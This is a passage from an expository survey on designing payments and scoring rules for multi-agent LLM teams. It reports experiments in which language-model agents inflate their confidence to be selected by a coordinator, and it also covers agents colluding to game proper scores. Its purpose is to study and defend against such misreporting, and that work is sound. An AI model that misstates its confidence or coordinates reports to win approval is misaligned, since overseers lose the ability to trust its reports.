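Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such a benefit. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents gathered material and a coordinator passed on the work of the two with the highest reports. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers held each agent's material and first stated confidence fixed, then asked the agent for a final probability under different payoffs described in the prompt.

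| Payoff described | Average change in report | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0% |
| Benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The eligible agents are those whose first report fell below the cutoff. The 95% intervals for the two changes are 0.196 to 0.249 and 0.053 to 0.088, so chance doesn't explain either change.

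The Brier score reduced the inflation, even though crossing the cutoff still raised an agent's expected payoff in practically every case. The benefit of crossing and the score's weight were both 1, and no report can exceed a belief by more than 1, so the expected penalty for inflating was almost always smaller than the benefit. The models inflated less than their payoffs justified, and a developer can't count on other models to do the same.

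This is clearer evidence than the medical experiment gave that models respond to a payoff in the prompt. But the reports were noisy. When the researchers repeated the question without any payoff, the answers differed from the first ones by an average of 0.185, up or down. Comparing with this baseline cancels the noise in the averages, but an individual agent's "belief" is still imprecise.

### Cancelling the benefit

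The simpler of the two repairs that Zhou and colleagues study takes the benefit back. They credit it to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who proposed it in 2011. Let *s* be 1 if the coordinator selects the agent and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the benefit *v* from being selected, and the coordinator adds the payment

$$-v\,s+\frac{z}{a}\,k\,[1-(r-y)^2].$$

The term −*vs* exactly cancels the agent's gain from selection, leaving only a proper score. Suppose selection is worth 0.1 to the builder, which believes 0.7 but must report 0.9 to be selected. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises its expected total from 0.79 to 0.85 without the term, but lowers it to 0.75 with the term.

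The fraction *z*/*a* accounts for random audits. After all the reports are in, the coordinator checks each agent's outcome with probability *a*, whether or not it selected that agent, and sets *z* to 1 if it checks the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by *a* keeps the average payment the same as if the coordinator had checked every outcome. Because the audits include rejected patches, the coordinator also scores the pessimistic reports it would miss if it tested only shipped patches.

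If the benefit is a term in a reward function that the developer wrote, cancelling it is the same as deleting that term. The repair is more useful when selection brings a benefit that the developer can quantify but can't remove, such as a larger share of later work.

### Charging for displacing another agent

The second repair is Zhou and colleagues' own. It keeps the compensation and the audited Brier score, then adds a credit and a charge. With one place to fill, the payment is

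$$-v\,s-\text{charge}+\frac{z}{a}\,\big(s\,y+k\,[1-(r-y)^2]\big).$$

The credit *sy* gives a selected agent one point if its work turns out to be good. The charge is the coordinator's loss from choosing this agent, calculated from the other agents' reports. When only one agent can be selected, its charge equals the highest report among its rivals, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. An agent that isn't selected is charged nothing.

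Suppose the builder believes 0.7 and a rival reports 0.8. It can be honest, or it can report 0.81 and take the place.

| Expected amount | Report 0.70, not selected | Report 0.81, selected |
|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit, after compensation | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for good work | 0 | 0.700 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | 0 | −0.800 |
| Brier score | 0.790 | 0.778 |
| Total | 0.790 | 0.678 |

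The builder loses 0.112 points by inflating its report, about nine times the 0.012 it would lose if the coordinator only cancelled the benefit. If the rival reported 0.6 instead, an honest builder would win the place and keep a surplus of 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues prove that under this payment, honest reporting is an agent's only best policy, whatever the others report. Wang's payments for marginal contribution belong to the same family, but they failed in the earlier example because the coordinator averaged the reports, which wasted honest information. Here the coordinator picks the agents with the highest reported probabilities. That is the right choice when the reports are honest, so an agent can't improve the result by exaggerating.

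Honest reporting is also the single best strategy when the coordinator only cancels the benefit. The charge adds a larger penalty for mistakes that change who gets selected. Close to a cutoff, the Brier penalty shrinks with the square of the gap, while the loss from the credit and charge shrinks only in proportion to it. Both proofs assume that agents are indifferent to risk, care only about the current round and act separately, so neither repair covers collusion.

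### Results with a calculator

The prompts in the first experiment covered neither repair. In a second experiment on the same 200 queries, Zhou and colleagues showed each model its recorded belief and the competing reports, and let it call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool didn't mark the best report, and the model still chose what to submit.

| Payment | Average gap between report and belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
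|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, benefit kept | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Benefit cancelled, displacement charged | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The models mostly followed their payoffs when a table listed them, but these results don't show that a model given only the payment formula would report honestly. With the benefit left in place, more agents crossed than in the first experiment (75.3% against 51.6%), perhaps because the tool made the gain from inflating easier to find. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

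The simpler repair did slightly better when the models used it. Its selections matched the honest ones 7 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5 points). Adding the charge reduced crossings, but they were very rare with or without it.

### Results with an optimiser

The remaining results come from a replay in which a program chose the reports. For each agent, it took the recorded belief, calculated the expected payoff of each permitted report and submitted the one with the highest. A replay can check the arithmetic of a payment and measure how sensitive the payment is to errors, but it doesn't show what a language model would do.

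With the benefit left in place, the program's reports never led to the same selection as honest ones. Search result quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.328, compared with 0.453 for honest reports. Both repairs restored the honest selection on every query when the program could submit the exact belief. In a separate test with 50 database faults and six specialist agents, the benchmark's measure of success for the top two picks was 0.627 with the benefit left in place and 0.907 with the second repair. The simpler repair also restored the honest selection on every fault, so cancelling the benefit was enough.

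The charge was more useful when the program made mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the program's payoff calculations, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases if the benefit was only cancelled and in 11.2% with the charge. A coordinator that only cancels the benefit can get similar protection by multiplying the weight of the Brier score by eight, but that multiplies the variance the audits add to the score by 64.

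An agent's reports could be distorted even when its beliefs were well calibrated. The program moved DeepSeek's reports the most when the benefit was left in place, although DeepSeek's recorded beliefs had a Brier loss of 0.138, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues caution that the size of the shift depends on how far each belief was from the cutoff and doesn't mean DeepSeek is the more strategic model.

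Restoring honest reports doesn't correct errors in the agents' beliefs. Across all six agents, the recorded beliefs had a Brier loss of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 an agent gets by always reporting 0.5. Letting the agents revise their beliefs together first cut the Brier loss to 0.198, but it also lowered the quality of the honest selection from 0.453 to 0.364. The revised probabilities were more accurate on average but less useful for telling which agent to pick.

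### Rare audits and misjudged benefits

Auditing fewer cases saves work but makes payments more variable. If the coordinator audits 10% of cases, a report with a Brier score of 0.9 earns 9 if it is audited and nothing otherwise. In Zhou and colleagues' replay, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high on the web queries, and 30.1 times as high on the database faults, as when every case was audited. On more than half of the queries and faults, the coordinator audited no agent.

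The increase can exceed a factor of ten because audits also add variance to payments that would otherwise be nearly constant. An agent indifferent to risk wouldn't care, but a developer who trains agents on such payments would get a much noisier signal. And as the earlier example shows, the best report for an agent that dislikes risk can differ from its belief.

Misjudging the benefit does more damage, because it brings back the incentive that the repair removed. If selection is worth 1.05 and the coordinator takes back 1, an agent still gains 0.05 by being selected. If the coordinator only cancels the benefit, any agent less than about 0.22 below the cutoff then gains by crossing it. With the charge and one place to fill, only agents less than about 0.05 below the cutoff gain by crossing it. If the coordinator takes back too much, being selected becomes a penalty, and an agent just above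 the cutoff does better by reporting just below it.

In the replay, a 5% error in the estimated benefit cut the share of queries with the honest selection from 100% to 46.5% with the charge, and to about 15% without it. This test is strict, since it counts a query as a failure if the selection or its order changes at all. But a developer will rarely know to within 5% what selection is worth to an agent, especially if the agent learned to value it during earlier training.

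### A cutoff that allows for inflation

The coordinator may not need honest reports to make an approval decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proves that a well-placed cutoff can sort agents exactly as the coordinator would if it knew their beliefs. The cutoff is set so high that only agents whose work deserves approval gain by inflating their reports.

Suppose again that shipping a bad patch carries a loss of 7 and holding back a good one a loss of 3, so the coordinator wants to ship patches with at least a 0.7 chance of being good. Shipping is worth *v* = 0.04 to the builder, and the Brier score has weight 1. The right cutoff is the report at which a builder that believes exactly 0.7 would spend the whole benefit on inflating:

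$$\text{cutoff}=0.7+\sqrt{v/k}=0.7+0.2=0.9.$$

| Builder's belief | Cost of reporting 0.9 | Best report | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.69 | 0.0441 | 0.69 | No |
| 0.71 | 0.0361 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | None | 0.95 | Yes |

Every patch above 0.7 ships and every patch below it is held back, although many of the reports are false. The paper's own example has a break-even probability of 0.4 and a benefit-to-weight ratio of 0.09, and the same formula gives its cutoff as 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

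A cutoff at 0.7, the obvious choice, does much worse than one at 0.9, because every builder whose belief is at least 0.5 would report 0.7 or more and get its patch shipped. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the coordinator gains 0.25 per patch with the 0.7 cutoff and 0.45 with the 0.9 cutoff, both compared with shipping nothing.

The right cutoff depends on the score. With the logarithmic score and the same benefit, the cutoff in this example would be about 0.82. The cutoff doesn't depend on how common each belief is, so the coordinator doesn't need to know how good its builders usually are.

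A sharp cutoff isn't necessary either. The coordinator could ship with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at 0.9. Builders above 0.7 would still do best to report at least 0.9. If the line were flatter, some of them would no longer be certain of approval, though the loss would be small if the line were only slightly too flat.

The method fails when approval is worth too much. A builder that believes 0.7 can inflate its report by at most 0.3, which lowers its expected score by 0.09. If shipping is worth more than that, some builders below 0.7 will claim certainty, and no cutoff can exclude them. The coordinator can restore the right incentives by approving only a random share of the agents that report 1, but it then rejects some good patches too. If shipping were worth 0.18, it could approve half of the agents that report 1. With the values from Zhou and colleagues'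 experiments, a benefit of 1 and a weight of 1, it could approve only 9%.

Like the repairs, the cutoff requires the coordinator to know what approval is worth, but small errors matter less. If the benefit is 0.042 rather than 0.04, a cutoff of 0.9 means that patches ship at a probability of 0.695 or higher, instead of 0.7. In the replay, the same percentage error changed more than half of the selections, though the benefit there was 25 times as large. A bigger problem is that one cutoff can't suit builders that value approval differently.

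This method makes the reports less informative. A builder that believes its patch has a 0.71 chance of passing and one that believes 0.89 both report 0.9. If beliefs are spread evenly and are correct, patches reported at 0.9 pass only 80% of the time. This doesn't matter if the coordinator uses the number only to approve or reject the patch, but it does if the coordinator also combines the number with the tester's or passes it to someone who decides how closely to monitor the patch. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* also proves that getting honest reports requires charging an approved agent exactly what approval is worth to it, as the first repair does. The same paper proves that this charge wouldn't improve the approval decisions when a suitable cutoff exists. So a coordinator should impose the charge only if someone will use the probabilities for something besides approval.

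### The credibility trilemma

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same conflict. They prove that if some tasks are too hard for an agent, it can't combine maximum helpfulness (choosing the action with the highest reward), optimal calibration and full autonomy (having the overseer approve everything it proposes).

The proof uses a task on which the most rewarding action has a success probability below the overseer's cutoff. A maximally helpful agent chooses that action, and an optimally calibrated one reports its true probability. The overseer doesn't reliably approve the action, so an agent with both properties lacks full autonomy. This shows that an overseer who turns down low reports will turn down some honest ones, even without any assumptions about training or a motive to lie. Whether this is troubling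 depends on the premises.

Some tasks are likely to fall below the cutoff. Most of the patches in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment failed, so an overseer who requires even a 50% chance of success should reject many of them.

The premise about calibration is much more demanding, because Lovén and colleagues require each report to equal the true success probability of that particular action. They acknowledge that the impossibility disappears under the usual definition, which compares reports with frequencies. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.95 chance of success and half have 0.65, and the overseer approves reports above 0.75. An agent that always reports 0.8 is calibrated in the usual sense, takes the best action every time and gets everything approved. But the overseer can't learn from its reports which tasks are risky, and that is a good reason to prefer the stricter definition.

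I find full autonomy the weakest premise, because an overseer who uses a cutoff doesn't want the agent to have it. In the worked example, the coordinator ships exactly the patches it should and holds back the rest. An honest agent that picks the best action and accepts that outcome loses only approvals its work didn't deserve. The trilemma does constrain a developer who promises all three properties at once, but it isn't evidence that oversight has to fail.

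The paper's separate claim that agents will *inflate* their reports needs more assumptions. The agent must gain more from approval than it loses in score, which is again the condition *v* > *kd*². In the basic model, the agent also knows its exact chance of success, but the overconfident reviewers described earlier didn't know theirs. Lovén and colleagues answer that training can inflate reports without this knowledge. If an agent's reports scatter around the honest value, those above the cutoff earn the extra reward, so training makes higher reports more common. They prove this for the Brier score and symmetric, bell-shaped scatter, and show that it can fail for other kinds of scatter.

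Their analysis of what a sensible overseer would do gives the same cutoff described above, but under narrower conditions: the score is the Brier score, all agents value approval equally, and no agent can switch to a safer action. An agent that can switch may prefer an easy task that it can honestly call safe over a useful one whose safety it would have to overstate.

Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a program drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. They report that the results confirmed all five of their hypotheses, with effects of 1.10 to 5.35 standard deviations, though they note that their estimation method exaggerates the upper end. They found the same pattern in two more families of open models. Inflated reports can be selected simply because they score higher, so the experiment is evidence about selection among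 answers rather than about how a model itself responds to incentives.

Both solutions that Lovén and colleagues propose give up full autonomy. In the first, the agent hands tasks it can't do reliably to a more capable person or system, and an outside mechanism enforces honest reporting. In the second, a critic with no stake in approval states the probability that decides whether the agent may act.

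In the example team, the second solution means using the reviewer's probability instead of the builder's to decide whether to ship a patch, and never rewarding the reviewer for patches that ship. This removes the motive to inflate the probability, but the reviewer can still make mistakes. The proof assumes that the reviewer knows the true probability. If its estimates are off by a small amount, the share of tasks it wrongly lets through grows in proportion to that amount, while its average Brier loss grows only with the square. A reviewer can therefore have a nearly perfect score and still approve a noticeable number of bad patches close to the cutoff.

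## Letting agents stake on their probabilities

If the reviewer gives a patch 0.8 and the tester gives it 0.3, the coordinator can't tell from the numbers alone whom to believe. The reviewer might have read all the code or only glanced at it. Even a report of 0.5 can come from the best-informed agent, such as a tester that has just found a reason to doubt a patch everyone else likes. One remedy is to let agents risk points on their reports. An agent that *stakes* many points claims to know more than the others about this question, and the coordinator can weight the probabilities by stake when it averages them.

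### Betting with the Brier score

The standard rule, weighted-score wagering, dates from 2008 and comes from *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, by Lambert, Langford and colleagues. Each agent states a probability and a stake *w*. After the outcome, its net payoff is

$$w_i\left(s_i-\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right),$$

where *s* is the Brier score and the fraction is the average score of all agents, weighted by stake. Here is an example with three agents:

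| Agent | Report | Stake | Payoff if the patch passes | Payoff if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 0.9 | 100 | +35.25 | −49.75 |
| Reviewer | 0.6 | 100 | +20.25 | −4.75 |
| Tester | 0.2 | 200 | −55.50 | +54.50 |

If the patch fails, the scores are 0.19, 0.64 and 0.96, and their average weighted by stake is 0.6875. The builder's score is 0.4975 below that average, so it loses 100 times that amount, or 49.75 points. The losers' points go to the winners, so gains and losses add up to zero and nobody has to supply extra points. The team's probability, also weighted by stake, is 0.475. This is lower than the plain average of 0.567 because the tester staked twice as much as each of the others.

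The builder supplied a quarter of the points, so its own score makes up a quarter of the average that is subtracted. Its payoff is 75 times its score, minus an amount that depends only on the other agents. Multiplying a strictly proper score by a fixed positive number doesn't change which report is best, so the builder should report its true probability. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) notes that any strictly proper score that stays between 0 and 1 works.

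An agent can't lose more than its stake, and it gains nothing by splitting the stake among several false names. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) proved in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* that the Brier version is essentially the only rule that treats all agents alike, pays more for accuracy, gives no advantage to false names and depends only on relative stakes.

### Two problems for agents that learn

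Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, give two reasons why this rule suits language models badly.

An agent that expects to beat the others' weighted average score should stake as much as the rules allow, because its expected payoff keeps rising with its stake. If it expects to do worse, it should stake nothing. Testers with expected advantages of 0.01 and 0.30 would therefore both stake the maximum, and the coordinator would give them the same weight.

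The other is that the proof of honesty assumes *immutable beliefs*, meaning that an agent wouldn't change its mind if it saw the others' bets. Suppose the builder stakes 100 and believes a patch has a 0.7 chance of being good, but knows that the tester, its only opponent, stakes 300 on bad patches and 100 on good ones. The builder's score is then multiplied by 75 if the patch is bad and by 50 if it is good. Because its score counts more when the patch is bad, the builder does best by lowering its report to about 0.61.

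The bias shrinks as the pool grows. If the builder staked 1% of the pool for bad patches and 2% for good ones, its best report would be 0.698. Lambert and colleagues therefore regard the bias as slight in large groups, but that doesn't apply to a team of four.

### Making the stake proportional to the advantage

Luo and colleagues propose a family of rules called WALLA (advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation). The payoff is

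$$w_i\,(s_i-b_{-i}-c\,w_i).$$

The baseline *b* measures how well the other agents did and doesn't depend on the agent's own report or stake. The last term is a penalty that grows with the square of the stake.

Each agent now does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. Its report affects only its own score, and that score is multiplied only by the stake it chose. In the example above, the tester's stake no longer changes how much the builder's score counts, so the builder has no reason to distort its report.

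To find the best stake, let *A* be the agent's expected advantage, its expected score minus the expected baseline. Its expected payoff is *wA* − *cw*², which has slope *A* − 2*cw*. The slope is zero at

$$w=\frac{A}{2c}.$$

With an advantage of 0.10 and a cost *c* of 0.5, the best stake is 0.10, and the expected gain is 0.010 − 0.005 = 0.005. Doubling the advantage doubles the best stake and quadruples the expected gain. An agent that expects no advantage stakes nothing, so its report drops out of the average.

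These results assume that the payoff is the agent's only incentive, and that assumption is less safe when stakes are small. Misreporting by *d* lowers the average payoff by *wd*². At a stake of 0.10, a builder that believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses 0.004 on average, a tenth of what it would lose under an ordinary Brier score with weight 1. It can also gain influence by staking 0.2 more than the best amount, which lowers its average payoff by only 0.02. A selection benefit could therefore distort both the report and the weight, even if it would be too small to outweigh the loss under a plain Brier score.

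### Two baselines, each with a flaw

The rule doesn't specify the baseline, and Luo and colleagues offer two versions. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other agents' scores. WALLA II takes the stake-weighted average of the other agents' probabilities and scores the result.

WALLA I allows arbitrage, a guaranteed gain whatever the outcome. Suppose two agents with equal stakes report 0.2 and 0.8. Their average score is 0.66 whether the patch passes or fails. A third agent that reports 0.5 scores 0.75 either way, an advantage of 0.09. If it stakes 0.09, it gains about 0.004 without knowing anything about the patch, and the coordinator gives weight to an uninformative report. Under WALLA II, the baseline is the score of the average report, which is also 0.75, so the gain disappears. This protection only covers one agent acting alone, and groups of agents raise separate problems.

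WALLA II lacks *normality*, the property that an agent never expects to gain when a rival's forecast moves closer to the agent's own belief. Suppose an agent believes the probability is 0.5. One rival reports 1, and another with twice the stake reports 0, so their stake-weighted average is 1/3. If the first rival changes its report to 0.5, the average falls to 1/6, which is further from 0.5, because the first rival's error had partly cancelled the second's. The agent's expected advantage rises from 0.03 to 0.11.

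Both versions also lack the older rule's zero-sum payoffs, so whoever runs the scheme may have to add points. With Brier scores between 0 and 1, the most they would have to add per question is 1/(4*c*), or half a point at *c* = 0.5, however many agents take part. A higher *c* lowers this limit but makes all the stakes smaller.

### Four frozen models with learned stakes

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two models specialised in medicine, Aloe and BioMistral. They froze all four and trained only the stakes:

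1. The model reads a question, and its output gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. A small separate network reads the model's internal state and sets a stake.
3. After the payout, the agent works out its advantage on that question from its own payout and stake, without seeing the others' reports.
4. Training moves the network toward the stake that would have been best in hindsight.

The models couldn't misreport, so the experiments show how useful learned stakes are as weights but don't test the incentive for honesty.

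The table compares WALLA I with a plain average and with stacking, in which a central network takes every model's internal state as input and learns the weights directly. Calibration errors are in brackets. PubMedQA contains yes/no questions about medical research, and one model per question received the relevant abstract. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. For ARC-Challenge, the researchers reused the stakes learned on MMLU.

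| Test | Plain average | WALLA I | Central stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe | 71.7% (0.02) | 87.0% (0.10) | 87.8% (0.08) |
| PubMedQA, four different models | 76.5% (0.12) | 82.1% (0.12) | 84.8% (0.08) |
| MedMCQA | 76.5% (0.08) | 81.2% (0.08) | 82.7% (0.02) |
| MMLU | 85.2% (0.05) | 86.8% (0.03) | 87.1% (0.02) |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.4% (0.07) | 89.9% (0.06) | 90.4% (0.02) |

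The researchers conclude that WALLA matches central methods. That is roughly right for accuracy, where the gaps were 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, but WALLA's calibration was worse than stacking's on all five tests. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, it also did no better than Gemma alone. A developer who controls all the agents can use stacking instead. WALLA is for teams whose agents belong to different companies that won't share their models' internal states.

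Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves cut WALLA's calibration error on MedMCQA from 0.076 to 0.021 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Correcting each model's calibration before the bets raised accuracy to 82.5% but also raised the team's calibration error to 0.106, probably because an average of calibrated reports tends to be underconfident, as in the earlier example of two agents at 0.8.

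The clearest case for stakes comes from BayesX, a set of artificial questions that Luo and colleagues built. The starting probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence moves the right answer toward 0.5, so the one copy of Gemma that sees it looks less sure than the others. On every question, confidence weighting ranked this copy last, while WALLA gave it the highest stake. With four copies, the team's probability was off by 0.09 on average under WALLA, 0.33 under a plain average and 0.44 under confidence weighting.

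With twelve copies, WALLA's gap grew to 0.24, while stacking's grew only from 0.06 to 0.08. WALLA's gap probably grew because the small stakes of eleven uninformed copies added up.

The training target may have encouraged such stakes. Suppose an agent beats the baseline by 0.5 on half its questions and loses by 0.5 on the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But the training target is the best stake in hindsight, which is 0.5 after each win and 0 after each loss, so the network learns to stake the average, 0.25. On MMLU, all four models lost points on average, two of them by more than the uncertainty interval, though they would have lost none by staking nothing. Luo and colleagues consider it an advantage that their training method keeps agents taking part.

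### Betting play money

A model can also choose a stake when prompted to. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 maths and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predict whether each answer would be right. In half the runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million units of an invented currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. They learned the results after each of the first three rounds.

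Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without. With nine runs of each kind, that difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose 12.0 points from the first round to the last with betting and 2.9 points without, but the betting runs started 4 points lower.

Stake size told more about correctness:

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
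| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Part of this pattern comes from timing. Each round had 150 bets, and their total couldn't exceed the predictor's funds. This limited the average bet to about 6,700 in the first round, but winnings raised the limit to about 29,000 by the last. Accuracy in the betting runs rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds, so large bets would have been right more often even if stakes had nothing to do with confidence.

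The task was also easy in that the answering models differed widely in accuracy. Four of them got at least 90% right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A predictor that always bet on the four and against the two would have been right 86% of the time, so the betting models may have learned little more than which answering models were usually right.

Todasco presents the stake as a confidence signal that a yes/no answer lacks, and the data support this. But the pilot didn't collect plain probabilities, so it can't show that stakes are *more* informative than those. At even odds, a predictor maximising its expected winnings would put the full 100,000 on its surest bets until its funds ran out, so the moderate stakes reflect caution or habit. Three of the nine betting runs overspent by about 0.2%, which is a good reason to have a program enforce the limits.

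### A market of near-identical traders

In a prediction market, agents buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. An automated market needs no trading partner, because a program always quotes a price. Under the most common design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader that moves the price from *p* to *r* receives

$$b\ln\frac{r}{p}\ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}\ \text{ if it doesn't}.$$

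The trader's profit is *b* times the logarithmic score of its new price minus that of the previous price. A trader that can afford the trade therefore maximises its expected profit by moving the price to the probability it believes. With *b* = 100, a trader that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 47 if the event happens and loses 92 if it doesn't.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction market run with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B as the agents. The agents chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. A fixed rule turned each agent's stated confidence into a trade, so the agents didn't work out their own best trades.

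The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. With an uncertainty of about 5 points on the market's figure, the two are indistinguishable. Markets of 5 to 40 agents did no better. The copies mostly failed on the same questions, and their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.70. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

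$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten agents count as about 1.4. Even a thousand would, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to *preference tuning*, a late stage of training that makes a model favour the kind of answer judges preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from just before and just after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. It rose more in a second pair of models, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the untuned model in that pair was hardly better than guessing.

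The comparison is good evidence that preference tuning makes copies of a model agree more, but that agreement largely reflects how consistently the model answers. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has perfectly correlated errors even if it is excellent. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% with tuning, so a developer would still want the tuned version but would gain less from running ten copies of it. The choice of benchmark may also inflate the correlations, since models pick up the same misconceptions from similar training text.

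Mixing models helped more than adding copies. Errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between models from four different families, against 0.68 within a family. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy, and the ten were still equivalent to only about two independent forecasters. This suggests that separate roles would make the example team's forecasts somewhat more independent, even if its agents share a model.

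The market held up better than debate against saboteurs. When nine of the ten agents had instructions to bet or argue against the truth, the market was right 60% of the time and the debate 44%. With only one saboteur, debate did better, at 74% to the market's 68%.

### Overconfidence and wealth

An agent that treats its own belief as final always expects to win. If the builder believes 0.9 and the tester 0.2, each expects to beat the other by (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49. Under WALLA with *c* = 0.5, both stake 0.49, so the coordinator just takes a plain average of their probabilities. The stakes carry information only if the agents allow for the chance that the other one knows more. The trained networks could learn to do this from their payouts, but a model prompted to name a stake may have no past payouts to learn from.

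Overconfidence therefore inflates weights as well as probabilities. On MedMCQA, Gemma was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.25, and it lost an average of 0.0093 points per question. After Luo and colleagues corrected its calibration, its average stake fell from 0.059 to 0.051 and its loss halved. In Begin and colleagues' market, agents usually claimed a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 regardless of their accuracy. Under the trading rule, each agent spent a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the price. When all agents claim nearly the same confidence, the size of a bet depends mostly on the price and the agent's wealth.

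Wealth can be a sensible weight under strict conditions. Luo and colleagues analyse agents that report honestly and stake everything they own on every question. With a suitable payout, each agent's share of the total wealth grows or shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\text{probability the agent gave to the outcome}}{\text{probability the team gave to the outcome}}.$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to which agent to trust. If two agents with equal wealth give a patch probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of passing, their shares of the wealth become 0.6 and 0.4 if it passes, or 0.2 and 0.8 if it fails. For four agents with equal starting wealth, the team's total logarithmic loss never exceeds the best agent's by more than ln 4, or about 1.4, over any number of questions.

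But the payout behind this result isn't strictly proper, so agents that want to win points could gain by exaggerating. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) points out that a wagering rule that rewards honesty doesn't by itself guarantee that the team keeps up with its best agent. A 2020 design by Rupert Freeman and colleagues rewards honesty and limits how far the team falls behind its best agent by having agents stake a fixed fraction of their wealth. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because the shortfall can grow with the square root of the number of questions.

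When agents choose their own stakes, their wealth depends on how boldly they bet as well as how accurate they are. In Todasco's pilot, one Mistral run and one Qwen run were almost equally accurate, at 82.3% and 83.3%, but finished with 4.8 million and 9.3 million coins. A coordinator that weighted them by wealth would give the Qwen run almost twice as much weight. Another Qwen run bet a single coin on every prediction in the first round and ended the round no richer, while a bolder run of the same model doubled its money.

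Early luck has a similar effect, because winners can place larger bets on later questions. (Questions that resolve late also tie up an agent's points.) WALLA avoids the build-up by setting new stakes for each question and keeping no running balance. A coordinator that runs a market can do the same by giving every agent an equal budget on each question, but it then has to track the agents' past accuracy separately.

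## When agents coordinate their reports or stakes

The scoring and staking rules so far assume that each agent chooses alone. If the tester and the reviewer can compare their beliefs before they report, they can raise their combined score whether the patch passes or fails, without learning anything about it.

### A gain whatever the outcome

Suppose the tester believes a patch has a 0.5 chance of passing, the reviewer believes 0.9, and each earns its Brier score. They both agree to report 0.7.

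| Reports | Total score if the patch passes | Total score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 (honest) | 0.75 + 0.99 = 1.74 | 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.94 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |
| Gain | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For any *n* reports with mean *r̄*, the total Brier loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i (r_i-y)^2 = n(\bar r-y)^2+\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The first part depends only on the mean. The second measures disagreement and doesn't involve the outcome *y*. Here it is 2 × 0.2², or 0.08. If all the agents report the mean, the first part stays the same and the second becomes zero.

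Neither agent would do this for its own score, because each expects to lose 0.04 and expects its partner to gain 0.12. They therefore need a way to share the gain. If the patch passes, the tester can give the reviewer 0.12 points, and if it fails, the reviewer can give the tester 0.28, which leaves each 0.04 ahead either way. Software agents may be unable to transfer points, but they don't need to if the developer rewards each of them with the team's total score.

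The statistician Simon French noticed the problem in the 1980s. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, called such a certain gain *arbitrage* and showed that every strictly proper score allows it whenever the members of a coalition disagree. (The arbitrage in the previous section was a certain gain for one agent acting alone.)

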